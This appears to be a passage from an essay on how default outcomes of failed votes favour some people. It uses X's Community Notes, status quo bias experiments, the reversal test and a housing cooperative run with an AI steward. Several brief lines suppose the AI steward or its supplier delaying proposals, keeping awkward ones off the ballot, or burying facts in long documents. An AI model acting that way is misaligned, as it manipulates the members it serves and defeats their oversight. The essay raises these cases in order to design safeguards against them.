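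The evidence does not show that the rule simply favours the right or the left. Among US posts for which someone had proposed a note, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found visible notes on 12.9 percent of those by right-leaning authors and 8.3 percent of those by left-leaning authors. Chuai and colleagues also found that notes on left-leaning authors' posts were more likely to disappear. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine only posts that still existed. If left-leaning authors delete corrected posts more often, the gap would look larger than it was. The rule also protects authors on both sides from opponents who want to attach misleading notes to accurate posts.

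The public data don't show how much harm comes from leaving notes undecided. Nobody has checked whether all the notes in that 85 percent are accurate, and many may be wrong, unnecessary or duplicates. X's public data on notes also leave out how often people shared a post, so they can't show how many people would have acted differently after seeing a correction. The 25 million views in the Los Angeles case don't measure how many people saw the rumour or how many believed it.

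X could keep its threshold and change what happens after a deadlock. Chuai and colleagues suggest that professional fact-checkers take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged posts. That would have worked for the Los Angeles rumour, which anyone could check against a public count, but it would be a poor way to settle whether a tax is fair. It would also bring back the complaint that fact-checkers are biased, which Community Notes was partly meant to avoid.

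A milder option is to show a neutral line saying that raters disagree, with a link to the official record where one exists. X would have to decide in advance which claims qualify and which records count. It would also need to ignore deadlocks that a few accounts create on purpose. Otherwise, people could attach the line to any accurate post by writing notes against it.

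## Testing whom a default favours

Most groups that use an AI have far fewer records than X, but they can still test a default before it takes effect if they know roughly what their members want.

### The audit

The auditor could be a member, an outside accountant or a second AI system. The audit has five steps:

1. List the groups that the default affects, including people who have no vote.
2. Calculate what each group gets under the default and under several plausible alternatives.
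3. Swap the default while holding everyone's preferences fixed, and see how far the outcome moves.
4. Find out who can make a vote fail, and whether they gain when it does.
5. Record who gets their way over many decisions.

For the first step, Bachmann and colleagues use a suitably broad definition of "stakeholders", which covers everyone affected and can include the public at large. The cooperative's list would include subtenants, and cleaners whose hours depend on the budget. It should also separate members by what they could lose, because two members may both want to spend 50 thousand when only one of them lives under the leak.

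The table below shows the second step for the maintenance budget, with a two-thirds threshold and all 100 members voting. As before, only the steward can make proposals, and it aims for the largest budget that will pass. The middle columns show how far the final budget is from each group's preferred budget. All amounts are in thousands.

| Default | Final budget | Favour 20 | Favour 30 | Favour 40 | Favour 50 | Favour 60 | Average distance |
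|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Spending stays at the default, whether that is 30 or 50. Members who favour 20 or 30 do better with a default of 30, and those who favour 50 or 60 do better with a default of 50. The middle group is 10 away from its favourite either way. The average distance is 14 in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at averages would miss that the default decides which 40 members come out ahead.

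The third step measures the default's influence:

influence = change in the outcome / change in the default

Changing the default from 30 thousand to 50 thousand moves the budget by 20 thousand although nobody has changed their mind, so the influence is 1. If the cooperative used simple majority rule and let anyone make proposals, the budget would be 40 thousand under either default, and the influence would be 0.

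Testing only two defaults can be misleading. Under simple majority rule with the steward as the only proposer, defaults of 30 thousand and 50 thousand both lead to a budget of 50 thousand, so the default seems to make no difference. But a default of zero leads to a budget of 80 thousand, and a default of 40 thousand leads to 40 thousand. The auditor should test at least zero, the current budget, the median member's favourite and a higher amount.

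Some preferences reasonably depend on the starting point. In Shapiro and Talmon's example, people's rankings of sites for a hospital may depend on where the hospital is now, partly because moving it is expensive. The auditor should therefore count the cost of switching as part of each outcome.

The fourth step is to look for people who could cause a failure and would gain from it. Any 34 members can block a proposal if everyone votes. With a default of 30, the 40 members who favour 20 or 30 can block every increase and gain by doing so. The steward can also cause a failure by sending out a proposal too late. If the steward's developer earns a share of spending, the developer gains whenever a proposed cut misses its deadline, so someone else should schedule votes on cuts. None of this proves misconduct, but the auditor should examine these failures first.

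For the fifth step, suppose 20 spending votes fail over several years, and the default suits the low spenders in 16 of them. If the default were equally likely to suit either side each time, it would suit the low spenders in 16 or more votes only about 0.6 percent of the time. With 10 failed votes, it would suit them in eight or more about 5 percent of the time, so a short record is weak evidence. Twenty failed votes about the same lift are much weaker evidence than 20 on separate matters. The auditor should also weigh the stakes, because losing one vote on the roof may matter more than winning 16 on light bulbs.

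### Status quo bias

The swap in the third step relies on people wanting the same things whatever the default is. Experiments suggest that people favour an existing arrangement partly because it exists, a tendency called status quo bias.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw all the options on equal terms. Others read that one of the options was already in place, for instance that the great-uncle's money was already invested in a particular company. The pooled answers roughly fitted two formulas:

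share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share on equal terms

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share on equal terms

An even split between two options would therefore become about 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. If the same formulas applied to the cooperative, a new roof would need 81 percent support on equal terms to get 67 percent of the actual vote. This extrapolation is speculative because the students had nothing at stake and the effect varied from question to question.

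In one question, which resembled a budget decision, students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought.

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Students' average allocation |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the previous figure by 200,000 raised the students' average choice by 47,000, about a quarter as much. The students could choose freely, so no voting rule caused this bias towards the previous figure. In a group with a supermajority rule, the bias would add to the protection the threshold already gives the status quo.

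Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' choice of health plan. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43 percent of those enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 23 percent of those who first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. The other age groups showed similar gaps. Some long-standing members may have had good reasons to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

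Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments. They found strong evidence of the bias in the questions about a budget, an investment and a choice of job, but little in the one about the colour of a car. They also describe earlier research on car insurance that resembles a swap test. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, 75 percent kept it. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for that right, only 20 percent bought it. Other differences between drivers in the two states are probably too small to explain such a large gap.

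The steward can reduce the bias by asking members for their preferred budget before it mentions the current one. A larger group could show the current budget to a random half of its members and compare the two halves' answers.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias in an argument. They suggested asking anyone who opposes increasing something whether they would support decreasing it. Someone who opposes both should explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord reason that only a few of the possible levels can be better than the levels on either side, so the present one is unlikely to be among them by chance. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise by medical means but hardly anyone would want to lower.

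A member may have good reasons to oppose both a larger and a smaller maintenance budget. Changing contractors may cost more than it saves, or a change in either direction may be risky. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, to account for such reasons.

Suppose a new insurance fee would reduce the repair budget from 40 thousand to 30 thousand, and the members raise their charges by 10 thousand to keep the budget at 40 thousand. Later the insurer drops the fee. If the members do nothing, they will have 50 thousand for repairs. If they would rather keep the higher charges than cut them and return to 40 thousand, they have a reason to think that raising the budget to 50 thousand would have been a good idea in the first place. The test works by separating the status quo from the reversion point.

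Critics disagree about who should have to justify their position. *Limits to human enhancement* argues that people who propose a change should show that it would make life better. *Normal Human Variation* argues that "blind" influences such as evolution are unlikely to have set human traits at the levels that best serve our values. That argument is stronger against Oregon's 1916 formula for school taxes than against a budget that members negotiated last year.

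Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, because people may have reason to protect valuable things that already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar view. A member might want to keep the garden's old pear tree without thinking that the cooperative should plant another. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's view doesn't support a sweeping objection to human enhancement, and may even favour enhancements that preserve what people value. Similarly, love of the tree is a reason to keep it, but not a reason to keep the budget at exactly 40 thousand. Nebel treats failing the reversal test as evidence, but not proof, of irrational bias.

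Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test can go wrong when equality matters. If the charge is the same for every flat, raising or lowering it for one flat would make the charges unequal, so a member can consistently oppose both changes.

The test can also mislead an auditor who applies it to a group's votes instead of one person's reasons. With a budget of 30 thousand and a two-thirds threshold, the cooperative rejects every increase and every cut. It would do the same at 50 thousand. The two budgets can't both be best, but no member needs to be biased or inconsistent, because the threshold alone produces this result. The auditor should change the threshold in the calculation before blaming the members' psychology.

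### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Many groups carry last year's budget forward if they can't agree on a new one. Members then have to consider how this year's vote will affect their bargaining position next year.

Suppose the default is 30 thousand and a hard winter makes every member want to spend 20 thousand more than usual, for one year only. If the default returns to 30 thousand afterwards, a budget of 50 thousand passes easily. Eighty members prefer it to the default, and the other 20, who usually favour 20 thousand, like the two equally.

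If this year's budget becomes the new default, the same proposal fails. Next year 50 thousand would lie in the gridlock interval, so no proposal to reduce it could pass. Members who usually favour 30 would be 20 closer to what they want this winter but 20 further away in every later year. If they care about at least two later years as much as this one, they vote no, and so do those who favour 20. The increase then gets 60 yes votes, seven too few, even though no member objects to it for this winter.

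Carrying spending forward can also help both sides. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, modelled two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to themselves. They compared public spending that continues until someone changes it with spending that the parties must agree on afresh each time. Continuing programmes led to more spending on the public good. Both parties also expected to do better with continuing programmes if the parties were patient, power changed hands often and their preferences weren't too far apart.

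A likely reason is that a party that may soon lose power values a default its opponent can't easily cut. The advantage is less certain in a cooperative where the same people always control the agenda or the members are deeply divided. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to parties that may value the public good differently over time, as the members do in the hard winter.

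### Remedies and how people can game them

An expiry date solves the hard-winter problem. The members can approve 50 thousand for one year and specify in the same decision that the default then returns to 30 thousand. Expiry is riskier for essential services, because in the 2014 model the public good received less when spending lapsed each year. It also lets a proposer threaten the members with no funding at all, as a default budget of zero does. Whoever controls renewals can keep postponing the expiry date, as the repeated extensions of glyphosate's approval illustrate. The cooperative should therefore limit the number of renewals and require a vote well before the deadline.

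Alternating defaults are a poor choice for a budget, even though they look fair. If the default were 30 thousand one year and 50 thousand the next, it would be an average of 20 thousand away from what members who favour 20 or 60 want, and 10 thousand away for everyone else. A constant default of 40 thousand gives members who favour 40 exactly what they want and leaves nobody else worse off on average. Alternation makes more sense when there is no middle option, such as whether the spare room is a gym or a workshop. The case for alternation rests mainly on arithmetic like this rather than on trials. Members can game it by delaying a vote until their preferred default is in force, or by signing a long contract during their year. Banning contracts that outlast the year would prevent the long contracts but not the delays.

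A penalty default makes someone with private information reveal it. The law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed the idea in 1989 for contracts that leave something out. Suppose a mill owner sends a broken part by carrier and will lose a lot of money if it arrives late. If the carrier is liable only for ordinary losses unless told otherwise, the owner has a reason to mention the larger risk, and the carrier can then take more care and charge for it. Ayres later acknowledged that, even in a simple model, the best rule can depend on subtle differences in what contracting costs each party.

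In the cooperative, the better-informed party is usually the steward, which may know the boiler's condition and have all the quotes. Cutting the heating budget to zero if the steward withholds the quotes would punish the members and strengthen the steward. It would be better to penalise the steward's supplier, for example by withholding its fee for any proposal that arrives without the inspection report and all the quotes. The supplier could hide the important facts in hundreds of pages, so the rule should require a one-page summary that the treasurer checks. A penalty default is little use when everyone knows the facts and members simply want different things.

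Compensation leaves the default in place but makes it less harmful to those it disadvantages. While a vote on the roof is deadlocked, the cooperative could reduce the charges of members who live under the leak. The other members would cover the cost, which also gives them a reason to settle. But asking the disadvantaged members how much compensation they should get would be unreliable even if they answered honestly.

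In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, students played the head of a firm choosing between an older office and a newer, more convenient one. Those who started in the old office would pay about 10 percent more rent to move. Those who started in the new one wanted a rent reduction of about 22 percent, measured on the same base, to move back. The value they put on the difference between the offices therefore depended on where they started. The cooperative should set payments before a dispute and keep them below the likely harm, so that nobody gains by prolonging the deadlock.

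**A public log of failed decisions makes the fifth step of the audit possible.** It should record each failed proposal, who drafted it, the vote, the default that took effect and the groups that gained. The evidence is that logs help outsiders find a pattern, as X's data did, but don't correct it by themselves. A steward could keep failures out of the log by never putting an awkward proposal to the vote, or hide one important failure among dozens of trivial ones. The treasurer should therefore keep the log, include requests that never reached a ballot, and sort entries by the money or harm at stake. To protect secret ballots, the log should give vote totals without voters' names.

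### No default is neutral

Every default favours some people over others. A default of 40 thousand favours the members in the middle. A coin toss favours a minority that would have lost a majority vote, and referring the matter to a committee favours members who have friends on it.

Some defaults are still easier to justify to the people who lose. A member who favours 60 thousand can object to a default of 40 thousand, but the cooperative has good answers. A default of 40 would beat any other figure in a majority vote, is closest on average to what members want, and leaves nobody more than 20 from their favourite. A default of 30 or 50 would leave some members 30 away. These answers are more convincing if the members adopted the default before they knew which proposals it would affect, and can change it later.

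These standards don't always agree. Suppose 60 members favoured 20 thousand and the other 40 favoured 60 thousand. A default of 20 thousand would be 16 thousand from members' preferences on average, but 40 thousand from what the minority wants. A default of 40 thousand would be 20 thousand from what every member wants. Distance also doesn't measure how much a cut would hurt particular members, such as those who depend on the lift. The auditor should show the members the average and the worst result for each group, and let them decide which matters more before the next vote fails.
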